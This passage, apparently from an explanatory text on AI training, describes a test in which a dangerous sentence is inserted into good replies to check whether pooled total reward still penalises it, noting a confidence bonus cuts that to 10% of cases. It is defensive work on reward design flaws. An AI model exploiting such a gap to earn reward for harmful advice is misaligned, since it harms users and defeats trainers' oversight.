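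The trainer can insert one dangerous sentence into each of several hundred good replies and count how often that sentence still gets a negative total reward after pooling. The trainer has to keep this figure separate from the average error, because the average can improve while the penalties for rare mistakes disappear.

In the earlier example with 1% harmful sentences, a harmful sentence still gets a negative score 96% of the time after pooling with a common weight. But with the bonus of 0.5 for confident advice, the total is negative only 10% of the time, compared with almost 100% without pooling. The test should therefore use the total reward the model receives in training.
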